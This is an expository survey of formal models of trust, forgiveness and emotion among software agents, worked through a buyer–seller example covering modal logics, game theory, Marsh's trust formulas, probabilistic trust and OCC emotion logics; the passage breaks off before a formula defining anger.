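# Formal models of trust, forgiveness and emotion among artificial agents

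## What a model of trust, forgiveness or emotion has to specify

Formal models of trust, forgiveness and emotion define these attitudes in logic, probability or game theory, precisely enough for a computer program to use them in reasoning and acting. Most come from research on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies programs ("agents") that pursue goals while interacting with other programs and with people. An agent might bid in an auction, share out work or order supplies. It cannot check everything the others do, so it needs some way to decide whom to depend on, when to stop depending on them, and whether to start again after a failure. People make these decisions partly by trusting, resenting and forgiving one another, and researchers have tried to give agents something similar.

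Most of the difficulties appear in a small example, in which a buyer agent orders machine parts from a seller agent, pays in advance and never receives them. The seller apologises, and a week later the buyer needs parts again. A good model should predict whether the buyer returns to the same seller, and should base that prediction on something that can properly be called trust or forgiveness.

### Beliefs, goals and intentions

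Many of the models describe an agent by what it believes, wants and intends. Those that explain social behaviour in this way, including by what agents believe about one another, are socio-cognitive models. Their notation comes from modal logic, the logic of operators such as "necessarily" and "believes that". The formula Bel_i φ reads "agent i believes that φ", where φ is any statement. Logicians interpret it through possible worlds, which are complete alternative ways that things could be. At a given world w there are some worlds that agent i cannot rule out as the actual one, and Bel_i φ is true at w exactly when φ is true in all of those. In symbols, with w R_i v for "at w, agent i cannot rule out v" and ⊨ for "makes true":

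w ⊨ Bel_i φ if and only if v ⊨ φ for every v such that w R_i v.

Here b is the buyer, s is the seller, and φ is the statement "the parts arrive on Friday". Just after paying, the buyer considers some worlds where the parts arrive on Friday and some where they do not. So neither Bel_b φ nor Bel_b ¬φ holds (¬ means "not"), and the buyer neither trusts nor distrusts the seller. If a tracking notice then rules out every world without a Friday delivery, Bel_b φ becomes true. The belief may still be false, because the actual world may not be among those the buyer considers. Operators can also be nested, so Bel_s Bel_b φ means that the seller believes that the buyer expects delivery on Friday. Guilt and apology often depend on beliefs of this form.

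This account of belief is idealised. An agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, however long the proof, because those consequences are true in every world where the beliefs are true. Belief is also all or nothing unless the modeller adds probabilities.

Goals are interpreted similarly, so Goal_i φ is true when φ holds in all the worlds that agent i is aiming for. An intention is a goal the agent has committed to, which means it plans around the goal and drops it only after achieving it or finding a reason to give it up. The seller may have intended to deliver on Friday but abandoned that intention when a larger order came in. For the buyer, this is worse news than a van breaking down, even though the goods don't arrive in either case.

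The same vocabulary can also describe emotions on cognitive theories, which hold that an emotion arises from an appraisal, a judgement of some event against one's goals and standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* entry, following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, describes resentment as moralised anger at a wrongdoer who seems to have shown too little goodwill. An agent therefore cannot resent another without some belief about the other's will. Formal models define such states by their causes and effects, with no claim that a program feels anything.

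### Games of cooperation and trust

Game theory starts from payoffs and needs no account of the players' internal states. Its standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the buyer is due to send its payment at the same moment as the seller is due to send the parts, and neither knows what the other has done. Each can cooperate (send what it owes) or defect (send nothing). The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the following payoffs in two computer tournaments around 1980. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell.

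| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller cooperates, the buyer gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the seller defects, the buyer gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The buyer does better by defecting either way, and the seller faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry points out that this argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. A buyer can be certain that the seller will cooperate and still do better by defecting. So trust, if it means only confidently expecting the other to cooperate, does not produce cooperation by itself.

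Repetition changes the problem because a player can respond to a defection in a later round. Tit-for-tat, which the game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of Axelrod's tournaments, the second against 62 other entries. Axelrod thought it won because it never defects first, is ready to retaliate and then to resume cooperation, does not try to outscore its opponent, and is simple. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in 63 per cent of the runs, but its success depended on which strategies it played against. In a field of 272 strategies, it finished below 16th, the highest place any of the original entries reached.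 Even against its original opponents, it dropped out of the top ten when a random 1 per cent of moves were flipped.

If a buyer and seller both play tit-for-tat and one shipment is lost, the buyer withholds payment in the next round while the seller, copying the buyer's last move, ships. They then swap roles every round, so each alternates between earning 5 and 0. That averages 2.5 a round, compared with 3 before the error. An apology cannot help, because tit-for-tat's only input is the other player's last move.

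Real buyers often pay first, and moving first requires trust. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) studied this with what most researchers now call the trust game. The first player has a stake and may send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends a whole stake of 10, the second receives 30 and can return 20, which leaves both better off than if no money had moved. But a second player who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing. In the experiment, 55 of 60 first players sent something, according to EconPort, a website on experimental economics. The players were anonymous, and the design excluded reputation, contracts and threats of punishment as explanations.

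Sending money and returning it are both cooperative moves, but only sending it is an act of trust. The second player already knows what the first has done, so returning money shows at most that the second player deserved the trust.

### Near relations

Smart et al. (2021) found no consensus on what trust means. Some accounts treat it as a belief and others as an emotion, with the belief accounts more popular among philosophers, scientists and engineers. There is more agreement that trust is reliance plus some further factor, which is how most philosophers and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry treat it. People can rely on an alarm clock and be disappointed when it fails, but they can be betrayed only by someone they trusted. This test goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. The trustor (the agent that trusts) counts on the trustee (the agent it trusts) to be both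 competent and willing, usually for a particular task, so the basic form is "A trusts B to do X". The trustor also accepts some risk. A buyer that tracks every van and pays only on delivery may rely heavily on the seller, but past some point its trust decreases as its monitoring increases.

Accounts of trust differ on what the further factor is. On risk-assessment views there isn't one, and trusting people just means judging that relying on them carries little risk, whatever their motives. Critics object that this erases the difference between trust and reliance. They look for a special motive in the trustee, such as goodwill or an interest in keeping the relationship going. These proposals also face counterexamples, such as a confidence trickster who relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

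*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) sets out some philosophers' argument that people can only rely on AI, not trust it, because real trust needs a trustee with motives such as goodwill, and AI has none. If that is right, a formal model of trust between two programs captures at most the structure of belief, goal and dependence in human trust. That may still be enough to predict when agents cooperate.

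Forgiveness is also easy to confuse with similar responses. In the standard case, a victim forgives a wrongdoer for an act while still believing that the act was wrong and that the wrongdoer had no good excuse. Requiring this belief excludes most other ways of getting over a failure. If the seller diverted the missing parts to a hospital whose generator had failed, the buyer may decide that the seller was justified and did no wrong. If a flood closed the road, the buyer excuses the seller because the failure was not its fault. If a disk fault wipes the buyer's record of the order, the buyer forgets. The buyer may well order again in all three cases, but it has not forgiven anything. It might also order again because nobody else makes the part, in which case it has reconciled with the seller but may still resent it.

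Game theorists use "forgiveness" more loosely, to mean cooperating again after a defection. In that sense, tit-for-tat forgives as soon as the other player returns to cooperation. But in the code that Knight and colleagues revived, the working part of Rapoport's program is a single instruction that copies the opponent's last move. It contains no belief that anyone did wrong, so it does not forgive in the philosophers' sense.

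Philosophers disagree about what changes when a victim forgives. Candidates include the victim's feelings, above all resentment; its judgement of the wrongdoer; its behaviour; and the obligations between the two, if "I forgive you" works like a promise to stop blaming. A buyer that accepts a seller's apology for late delivery but still collects the penalty has forgiven the seller under some of these theories but not others. Pamela Hieronymi's account is perhaps the easiest to connect with an apology, because it holds that resentment gives way when the victim learns that the wrong no longer carries a threatening message. Critics reply that people can forgive regardless of what they believe about the message.

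### Analysing first and computing afterwards

*The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems* (Jones, Artikis and Pitt, 2012) proposes a method for turning distinctions like these into a working program. The designer begins with observed social behaviour and describes it in ordinary words such as "trust" or "role". The designer then analyses the concept in a formal language, identifying its elements and the principles by which they combine. Modal logic is the paper's main example of such a language, but the method does not require it. At this stage the designer chooses a language for its ability to express the distinctions that matter and ignores how much computation it would need. The designer next translates the analysis into a language that a machine can process, which must also run efficiently and support the required computations. The final stage, "principled operationalisation",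 turns this into a model of the actual system, and the designer knows at each point what has been left out and why.

Jones and colleagues accept that a machine version of a concept will simplify it, but they object to designers simplifying before they have a clear picture of the concept, because nobody can then judge whether the finished system reflects it. One of their examples is a published model of normative power, such as a professor's power to oblige a student to write a paper. The model identifies who holds the power with a predicate, professor(x), but explains what holding it means only in the English gloss. A number labelled "trust" that goes up after each delivery has the same defect. Jones and colleagues also cite a survey of eighteen computational models of trust, only one of which combined a conceptual analysis with an implementation. Keeping analysis and implementation as separate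 stages also exposes gaps in the analysis. For example, an analysis in logic can leave out time, which a program needs to decide whether a delivery is late.

Their argument relies on examples and does not compare systems built with and without the method. Tit-for-tat is an awkward case for the argument, because it was a one-line program with no analysis of forgiveness, yet it outscored dozens of more elaborate ones. But a designer could not tell from that program whether it had forgiven or excused the seller, and the difference matters to a buyer who has a flood report.

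### Five requirements

The philosophy, the games and the design method together suggest that a model has to specify five things. One is what the attitude is about. An agent trusts a trustee with a task, forgives a wrongdoer for an act, and resents an offence. A buyer may trust the seller with standard bolts but not with custom castings, which a single score per seller cannot represent.

A model must also specify what evidence changes the attitude. The missed delivery counts against the seller's competence if the seller had run out of stock, and against its willingness if it sold the parts to someone else. The apology is mostly evidence of willingness, and the model must specify how much it counts when the seller loses nothing by apologizing.

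A model must also specify how trust affects action, which belief alone does not determine, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Agents can also trust without favourable evidence. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager who they suspect will misuse it, hoping that the trust will make the teenager more responsible. A buyer could place a small order with the seller for the same reason, but a rule that permits orders only above some threshold of estimated reliability would prevent this.

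Fourth, a model of trust must distinguish it from reliance and cooperation, and a model of forgiveness must distinguish it from excusing and forgetting. These can produce the same behaviour at first, but a difference should show in how the agent responds to the next failure. A buyer that forgave the first missed delivery can count the next as a second offence. A buyer that excused the first has no earlier offence to count, and one that forgot it does not know there was an earlier failure.

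Finally, a program needs a procedure for computing the attitude, and an experimenter needs something to observe. Obvious measures can mislead. The amount a first mover sends in the trust game, for example, reflects generosity as well as trust. Ashraf et al. (2006) note in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that first movers lose money on average, and they cite comparisons with a game in which the recipient cannot send anything back. Those comparisons attribute only a small part of the money sent to an expectation of return. Questionnaires, on the other hand, can miss trust that shows in behaviour. Everett and colleagues describe a study whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally on advice from either.

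## Definitions of trust in logic and in numbers

Several formal models of trust start from an analysis by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council. In this analysis, the trustor has a goal and believes that the trustee can do some action, that the action would achieve the goal, and that the trustee intends to do it. So the buyer trusts the seller to ship the parts if it wants the parts and believes that the seller can ship them, that they will arrive if shipped, and that the seller intends to ship them.

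The rival view, common in economics and game theory, is that trust is just the probability the trustor assigns to the trustee doing what is expected. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, concede that if this were right the word "trust" would be redundant, as the economist Oliver Williamson had argued about commerce. But they object that the probability must be based on something. In their example, an anxious father questions his son about the young man accompanying his daughter. The father asks about the man's character and morals but not the colour of his car, and a bare probability cannot explain why. They also argue that a trustor who doubts the trustee's competence will take different precautions from one who doubts its willingness. The buyer can ask for an inventory if it suspects that the seller has no stock, but a penalty clause is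 more useful if it suspects that the seller will pocket the money.

A defender of the probability view could accept most of this, since a trustee's character is evidence that changes the probabilities. The argument is compatible with expressing trust as a number, as long as the number is based on a model of the trustee.

### Trust here and now

In *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2008) translated the four conditions into modal logic. They used them to define occurrent trust, which is trust that a particular agent will do a particular thing here and now. Agent i has occurrent trust in agent j to do action α, in order to achieve φ, when all four of these formulas are true.

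| Condition | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pref_i Eventually φ | The buyer wants to have the parts |
| Ability | Bel_i ¬After_j:α ⊥ | It believes that the seller can ship them |
| Effect | Bel_i After_j:α φ | It believes that if the seller ships them, it will have them |
| Intention | Bel_i Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤ | It believes that the seller intends to ship them now |

Pref_i ("agent i prefers that") works like the goal operator described earlier, and a goal is a preference for futures in which φ eventually comes true. If the buyer has no use for the parts, it may still predict that the seller will ship them, but Castelfranchi and Falcone would not call that trust. The formula captures the need for a goal only partly, because every agent trivially prefers that logical truths eventually hold. An agent that merely predicts an action therefore also "trusts" the other to do it,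 with a goal such as "it will either rain or not rain". The usual remedy, which Herzig and colleagues mention but leave out for simplicity, is to add that the agent does not already believe φ.

After_j:α φ means that φ is true after every possible way for j to do α. The symbol ⊥ stands for a statement that is always false, so After_j:α ⊥ holds only if j has no possible way to do α, and ¬After_j:α ⊥ means that j can do it. If the buyer believes that the seller has sold out, this condition fails, and the buyer distrusts the seller's ability but may still think well of its intentions.

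The effect condition uses the same operator with φ in place of ⊥. It fails if the buyer believes that the parts could go astray because the seller has an old address or uses a careless carrier. The buyer then distrusts the circumstances, and may only need to suggest another carrier. If there is no possible way of doing α, everything is true after every way of doing it, so a buyer that thinks the seller has sold out automatically also believes that shipping would deliver the parts. A program that looks for the reason behind a lack of trust should therefore check ability first.

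Does_j:α φ means that j is about to do α and that φ will be true afterwards. Does_j:α ⊤ means only that j is about to do α, because ⊤ is always true. An axiom links the two operators: if j is about to do α with φ true afterwards, then it is possible to do α with that result. An intention is a preference for doing the action now. If the buyer believes that the seller prefers to keep both the parts and the money, it distrusts the seller's will. Of the four failures, only this one gives the buyer grounds for resentment. In *Trust in complex actions*, Bourdon, Feuillade and colleagues class intention as an internal condition, on the trustee's mind, and ability as an external one, on the world.

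The definition does not depend on why the trustee intends to act. A seller that ships only because it fears a lawsuit meets it just as well as one that cares about its customers. Philosophers who think trust requires goodwill would call the first case reliance. The definition excludes the alarm clock, which has no intentions, but is otherwise close to the risk-assessment views.

### Lasting trust and reputation

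In a week when the buyer needs no parts, it has no current goal and therefore no occurrent trust in the seller, but it may still regard the seller as trustworthy. Herzig and colleagues therefore define dispositional trust, the trust that an agent would do a kind of thing whenever certain conditions hold. The formula "Henceforth φ" means that φ is true from now on, and each κ (kappa) stands for a set of conditions.

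| Condition | Formula | What κ might include |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | ¬Bel_i Henceforth ¬Pref_i Eventually φ | |
| Ability | Bel_i Henceforth (κ_able → ¬After_j:α ⊥) | The seller has some address for the buyer, right or wrong |
| Effect | Bel_i Henceforth (κ_effect → After_j:α φ) | The address is right and the post is not on strike |
| Intention | Bel_i Henceforth (κ_intend → Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤) | The seller believes that the buyer has ordered and paid |

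The goal formula is weaker than before. It requires only that the buyer does not rule out wanting the parts one day.

Herzig and colleagues prove that dispositional trust becomes occurrent trust when the trustor acquires the goal and believes that all the κ conditions hold. The buyer believes that, from now on, if the seller knows about the payment, it intends to ship. Since the buyer also believes that the seller knows about the payment now, it believes that the seller intends to ship. The same reasoning applies to ability and effect. The converse fails because a buyer can trust a seller once without believing anything about its future conduct.

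If the buyer learns that the seller missed the delivery because a flood had closed the road, then one of the conditions in κ_effect was false. The buyer excuses the seller by keeping its belief about what happens when the conditions hold, and it can order again once the road opens. But if the buyer is satisfied that every condition held and that the seller kept the parts, then its belief about the seller's intentions was false and the buyer has to revise it.

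The content of κ_intend also affects what the buyer should predict. In one version, the seller intends to ship whenever it believes the buyer wants it to, and in another, whenever it believes it is obliged to. A seller of the second kind may stop when the contract ends, even if the buyer still wants parts.

Herzig and colleagues leave the κ conditions to the modeller, which is a weakness because a buyer could protect its trust from any evidence by adding a condition after each failure. After two failures, for example, the buyer could hold that the seller ships when it knows about the payment, unless a larger order comes in or it is a Monday. The definition also does not require that the conditions can all be true together, so it allows dispositional trust that could never become occurrent. Herzig and colleagues point this out and give a formula that would prevent it. Limiting the exceptions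 a buyer can add is harder, because it takes knowledge of the particular trade.

Reputation has the same structure, with a group in place of the trustor. Its definition replaces Bel_i in the table with GroupBelief_I and Pref_i with GroupPref_I, where I is the group. Here, a group believes something when its members publicly accept it. Suppose a trade association regards the seller as reliable, but one member has heard privately that the seller is about to close and doesn't believe it will deliver. The seller still has its reputation, and the member knows this. Herzig and colleagues therefore reject the more familiar notion of common belief, which would require every member to hold the belief personally. They interpret a group's goals broadly, as whatever should be the case according to the group, and do not specify how these relate to the members' own goals.

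Herzig and colleagues then compare their definition with five earlier ones on eight features. All six make reputation the result of a collective process. eBay's rating system has none of the other seven features, such as a distinction between a seller's abilities and its intentions. None of the five earlier definitions covers whether the action would achieve the group's goal. Herzig and colleagues took the features from their own definition, so it necessarily has all eight, but the comparison still shows what a star rating leaves out. For example, a slow, honest seller and a fast, occasionally dishonest one can have the same rating, though a buyer in a hurry would want to tell them apart.

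### Marsh's formulas

In this logic, trust is either present or absent. The effect condition is especially strict because it covers every possible way of doing the action. A buyer that thinks the post loses one parcel in ten thousand does not believe that shipping will deliver the parts, so it does not trust the seller. Herzig and colleagues suggest that a fuller version could require only that the action make the goal more probable. The stakes don't affect trust unless they change the buyer's beliefs. A buyer with the same beliefs about an order for a box of bolts and an order for a year's supply of castings trusts the seller with both orders or with neither. The formulas also don't connect trusting the seller with paying it in advance.

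In *Principles of trust for MAS* (1998), Castelfranchi and Falcone derive a degree of trust from the trustor's beliefs and use it to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to delegate. In their 2000 paper, the trustor also estimates the risk and has a personal threshold for accepting it.

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, had already built a model around that decision. In this doctoral thesis, x's general trust in y is a number from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excludes +1 because it would be blind trust, which involves no weighing of evidence. There is also a separate number for each situation, since Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. The formula for this situational trust, where α now stands for a situation, is:

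T_x(y, α) = U_x(α) × I_x(α) × T̂_x(y)

U_x(α) is the utility of the situation to x, from −1 to +1, and I_x(α) is its importance, from 0 to 1. T̂_x(y) is x's estimate of its general trust in y, drawn from their past dealings in similar situations. An optimist uses the highest past value, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the mean. Agent x cooperates if its situational trust is above a threshold:

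Cooperation Threshold_x(α) = (Perceived Risk_x(α) / (Perceived Competence_x(y, α) + T̂_x(y))) × I_x(α)

Suppose the buyer's trust in the seller was 0.8 on two earlier occasions and 0.2 after the missed delivery. The buyer now considers a new order with a utility of 0.8, an importance of 0.5 and a perceived risk of 0.4, and rates the seller's competence at 0.9. Its decision depends on its temperament.

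| Buyer | T̂ | Situational trust | Threshold | Orders again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Realist | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Pessimist | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 | No |

The logic could not produce a definite prediction like this one. The prediction also depends on the stakes, so the realist would stop ordering if the perceived risk rose to 0.72.

In these formulas, importance multiplies both the situational trust and the threshold, so it cancels out, and the buyer makes the same decision whether the order is trivial or vital. If importance is zero, both quantities are zero. Marsh concludes that the agent will then always cooperate, but under the rule as printed it never would, because trust must be above the threshold. Marsh also offers a variant for urgent jobs, in which importance divides the threshold instead of multiplying it and so no longer cancels out.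 But importance is never more than 1, so dividing by it can never lower the threshold. The realist's threshold becomes 0.53 and the realist no longer orders, although the variant is meant to get urgent jobs done. Marsh calls this result paradoxical.

Negative trust values cause a worse problem, because a higher risk can make the buyer place an order it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the buyer strongly distrusts the seller, with T̂ at −0.8, and rates its competence at only 0.3. The utility and importance are as before, so situational trust is −0.32. With a perceived risk of 0.2, the threshold is −0.2 and the buyer rightly refuses. If the risk doubles to 0.4, the threshold drops to −0.4, which is below −0.32, and the buyer places the order. Marsh recognises that negative thresholds make no sense and suggests returning to an earlier formula that divides risk by competence alone. With that formula,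 the buyer refuses at both levels of risk.

Marsh wrote that he would prefer to be "obviously wrong rather than imprecise", and errors like these are fairly easy to find and fix. Omissions are harder to fix. The 0.2 that followed the missed delivery would be the same whether the cause was a flood, an empty warehouse or theft. The threshold formula includes perceived competence, but it simply adds this to general trust and has no term for circumstances such as a closed road. A general trust of 0 may mean that the two agents have never met, or that good and bad experiences have cancelled out. Utility also affects trust oddly. If the order becomes twice as useful to the buyer, its situational trust in the seller doubles, though it has learned nothing new about the seller. A buyer using these formulas could stop ordering at a sensible point, but it couldn't work out whether a flood report, a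 restocked warehouse or an apology should lead it to order again.

### Probabilities for competence and willingness

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) keeps Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between competence and willingness and gives each a probability. Its models are games with chance events, in which each agent has goals and one current intention that determines how it acts. Agents can see one another's actions but not one another's goals or intentions. Each agent starts with probabilities for the others' goals and intentions, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as they act. An agent's belief at any point is a probability distribution over all the histories that fit what it has seen.

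The two kinds of trust depend on two sets of intentions. An agent's legal intentions are all those it could adopt. Its possible intentions are the ones that it might really adopt, given what has happened. Let Bel_i(h) be the probability that i assigns to history h, and let P(ψ | h, x) be the probability of outcome ψ if j adopts intention x after h. In slightly simplified notation:

Trust in competence = the sum over all h of Bel_i(h) × the highest P(ψ | h, x) among j's legal intentions

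Trust in willingness = the sum over all h of Bel_i(h) × the lowest P(ψ | h, x) among j's possible intentions

These apply to statements that trust is at least some amount; for "at most", the highest and lowest swap. Huang and colleagues call the second quantity disposition trust. It concerns what the trustee is willing to do now, and is different from the dispositional trust that Herzig and colleagues define.

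Their example is a version of the trust game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the 15 dollars into 40 and either shares it equally or keeps it all. Bob may be an investor, who wants long-term profit, or an opportunist, and Alice gives each a probability of 1/2. An opportunist keeps the money. An investor shares it if he is more than 70 per cent sure that Alice is the active type, who invests 90 per cent of the time, rather than the passive type, who invests 30 per cent of the time. Bob starts out 2/3 sure that she is active. Once she invests, his belief rises to (2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7, or about 86 per cent, so he shares the money if he is an investor.

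Alice's trust in Bob's competence to share is 1, because he could share whichever type he is. Her trust in his willingness is 1/2, the probability that he is an investor. But her belief that he will share is 3/8, because she wrongly thinks that an investor shares three times in four.

Oddly, the formula puts Alice's trust in Bob's willingness at 1/2, although she expects him to share with a probability of only 3/8. The formula uses the intentions that Bob would really adopt, which Alice cannot observe, so the result partly measures how trustworthy Bob is. The difference could change a prediction. If Alice cares only about money, she should keep her 10 dollars when the probability is 3/8, because a 3/8 chance of 20 dollars is worth 7.50. At 1/2 she would be indifferent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe an alternative that uses the trustor's own estimates, which would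 give 3/8 here. They chose the simpler version partly to avoid modelling one agent's beliefs about another's estimates.

Trust in willingness can never be higher than trust in competence, because possible intentions are always legal ones. A seller that is eager to ship but has no stock therefore gets a low score for both. A gap between the two scores reveals unwillingness. The probabilities also combine ability with effect, so a low score for "the parts arrive" could be due to an empty warehouse or a bad postal service. A modeller can separate these by also calculating trust for "the seller ships the parts".

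In this framework, trust can affect action through what Huang and colleagues call guards. These are conditions on an agent's beliefs or trust that must hold before the agent adopts an intention, such as Bob's 70 per cent threshold. A guard might let a buyer pay in advance only when its trust in the seller's willingness is at least 0.9. The modeller has to choose that figure, whereas Marsh tried to calculate his threshold from the risk.

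### What an algorithm can check

A precise definition might let a computer check statements about trust before anyone deploys the agents. For example, a designer might want to know whether a buyer could ever come to trust a dishonest seller. This task, called model checking, takes a finite description of the game and a statement in the logic, and decides whether the statement is true at the start of the game.

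Huang and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable: no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. This holds even for statements about a single agent's beliefs in a system with no guards. Working out agents' intentions from their guards is also undecidable. The proof uses probabilistic automata, simple machines that move at random between a finite number of states as they read a string of symbols. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can always tell whether some string brings such a machine to an accepting state with at least a given probability. An agent's belief is likewise a set of probabilities that changes with each observation, and the agent may pass through an unlimited number of different beliefs. An algorithm that could always decide statements about belief would also solve the automata problem, so no such algorithm exists.

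Huang and colleagues then find three restricted kinds of statement that an algorithm can check. One kind covers only a fixed number of future steps, for example "on every course of events, the buyer will trust the seller again within ten steps". It can include guards and beliefs about other agents' trust, up to a fixed depth. The algorithm's running time may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. They also show that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely.

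Another kind of statement has no time limit, for example "the buyer's trust in the seller never falls below 0.8". Such a statement can concern only one agent's beliefs and trust, without nesting, and the system must satisfy a technical condition that keeps the agent's assessments stable when it returns to a similar state of uncertainty. Checking these statements takes at most a polynomial amount of memory.

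The last kind is narrow but can be checked in polynomial time. It covers statements about whether an agent will become certain of something that, once true, stays true. An example is "once the seller has shipped the parts, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the buyer will eventually be certain that they have been shipped".

Neither of the two kinds without a time limit allows guards. So an algorithm can check whether a buyer will trust a seller again within ten steps, but if trust influences the agents' intentions, none of these results covers whether the buyer will ever trust the seller again. A limit of ten or a hundred steps may be enough for many practical purposes. Huang and colleagues left building a model checker to later work, and their only example is the game between Alice and Bob. Their results concern what a computer can work out from the definitions, and they did not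 test whether agents behave as the definitions predict.

They also suggest that the problem, which is undecidable when agents remember everything they have observed, would become decidable if agents discarded sufficiently old memories. People give more weight to recent experience, so this might also make the model more realistic. But a buyer could then discard its memory of a missed delivery before deciding whether to forgive it.

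## Definitions of emotions and of forgiveness

Anger, gratitude and forgiveness all depend on a judgement of what another agent did, which the definitions of trust do not cover. A buyer that learns why its parts never arrived can use those definitions only to work out which of its beliefs about the seller were false. Several formal models take their account of such judgements from a theory that Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988.

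### What emotions are about

In this theory, an emotion is a positive or negative reaction to something a person has appraised. People judge events by whether they help or hinder their goals, actions by whether they meet or violate standards, and objects by whether they suit their tastes. The theory distinguishes 22 types of emotion.

| What the person appraises | Judged against | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
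| An event, for oneself | Goals | Joy, distress, hope, fear, satisfaction, fears confirmed, relief, disappointment |
| An event, for someone else | Goals | Happy for, sorry for, resentment, gloating |
| An action | Standards | Pride, shame, admiration, reproach |
| An action and its consequences | Standards and goals | Gratification, remorse, gratitude, anger |
| An object | Tastes | Love, hate |

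In this theory, "resentment" has the unusual meaning of displeasure at someone else's good fortune, such as an incompetent colleague's pay rise. The resentment that philosophers connect with forgiveness is a response to a wrong, so it is closer to reproach or anger in the theory.

Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009), in *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, translated 20 of the theory's 22 emotion types into modal logic. They chose the theory partly because Ortony, Clore and Collins (OCC) wrote it with artificial intelligence in mind. It also relies on beliefs, desires and standards, which logicians had already studied. They admit that the theory is far more popular in computer science than in psychology. They left out love and hate, which would need a more expressive logic that can describe the properties of objects.

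### Joy, reproach, anger and gratitude

Their logic has several operators besides belief. Des_i φ means that φ is desirable for agent i, Idl_i φ means that φ ought to be the case by standards that i accepts, and Prob_i φ means that i thinks φ is more likely than not. Happens_j:α φ means that j is about to do α and that φ will be true afterwards. Done_j:α φ means that j has just done α and that φ was true beforehand.

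| Emotion | Formula |
|---|---|
| Joy | Bel_i φ ∧ Des_i φ |
| Distress | Bel_i φ ∧ Des_i ¬φ |
| Reproach | Bel_i Done_j:α (Idl_i ¬Happens_j:α φ ∧ Prob_i After_j:α ¬φ) ∧ Bel_i φ |
| Admiration | Bel_i Done_j:α (Idl_i Happens_j:α φ ∧ Prob_i After_j:α ¬φ) ∧ Bel_i φ |
| Anger | Reproach and distress |
| Gratitude | Admiration and joy |

Agent i reproaches agent j if i believes that j has just done α and that φ is now true, and if, before the action, i's standards were that j ought not to do α with that result and i thought that j probably wouldn't.

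Suppose the seller sold the buyer's parts to another customer. Then α is that sale, and φ is the statement that the buyer has no parts. The buyer reproaches the seller if it thinks sellers should not do this to customers who have paid, and it did not expect this seller to do so. The buyer is also distressed because it wants the parts, and reproach combined with distress is anger. A buyer that no longer wanted the parts would reproach the seller without being angry.

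Suppose instead that the seller ran out of stock and drove overnight to fetch the parts from a rival. The buyer is grateful if it approves of the seller's action, did not expect it and wants the parts. A routine delivery brings the buyer joy but not gratitude, because the buyer expected it.

These definitions distinguish forgiveness from some cases that are easily confused with it. If the seller diverted the parts to a hospital, the buyer may decide that this violated no standard. The buyer is then distressed but does not reproach the seller. If a flood closed the road before the van left, the seller has done nothing for the buyer to reproach.

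The flood is harder to model if the van had already left. One of the theory's original examples is a woman who is angry with her husband for forgetting to buy groceries. Adam and colleagues treat his shopping trip as the action and the lack of groceries as its result. A modeller could likewise treat sending the van as the seller's action and the lack of parts as its result, which would make the buyer angry with the seller about a flood. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that their logic cannot express that the outcome would have been different if the seller had acted differently, so the modeller has to decide which actions caused which results.

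Adam and colleagues included the condition about expectations because people often obey the law without feeling proud and break minor rules without feeling ashamed. But, oddly, it also stops the buyer from getting angry at a seller who habitually cheats. After enough failures, the buyer thinks the seller will probably sell the parts to someone else, and therefore cannot reproach the seller for doing it.

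Because Adam and colleagues write the definitions as formulas, they can prove what follows from them. For example, an agent cannot be both grateful and angry about the same action and result. An agent that remembers hoping for something, and now knows whether it happened, must be either satisfied or disappointed. They also found a gap in the original theory, which allows someone to be happy for a friend who will never hear the good news. They had to add the condition that the friend will probably hear it before they could prove that a person who is happy for a friend expects the friend to feel joy.

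The definitions are judged by how many emotions they cover, whether they fit the original examples, and whether the theorems are intuitive. None of these criteria concerns how people or programs behave. As defined, the emotions have no intensity and do not fade, so joy lasts as long as the agent has the belief and desire that define it.

### From betrayed trust to anger

Bonnefon, Longin and Nguyen (2009), in *Relation of Trust and Social Emotions*, combined trust and emotions in one logic and derived links between them. Their definition of trust is close to the occurrent trust of Herzig and colleagues, but with a weaker ability condition: the trustor need only not believe that the trustee is unable to act. Their definition of anger leaves out expectations. With ∼α for not doing α, agent i is angry with j for not doing α when this formula is true:

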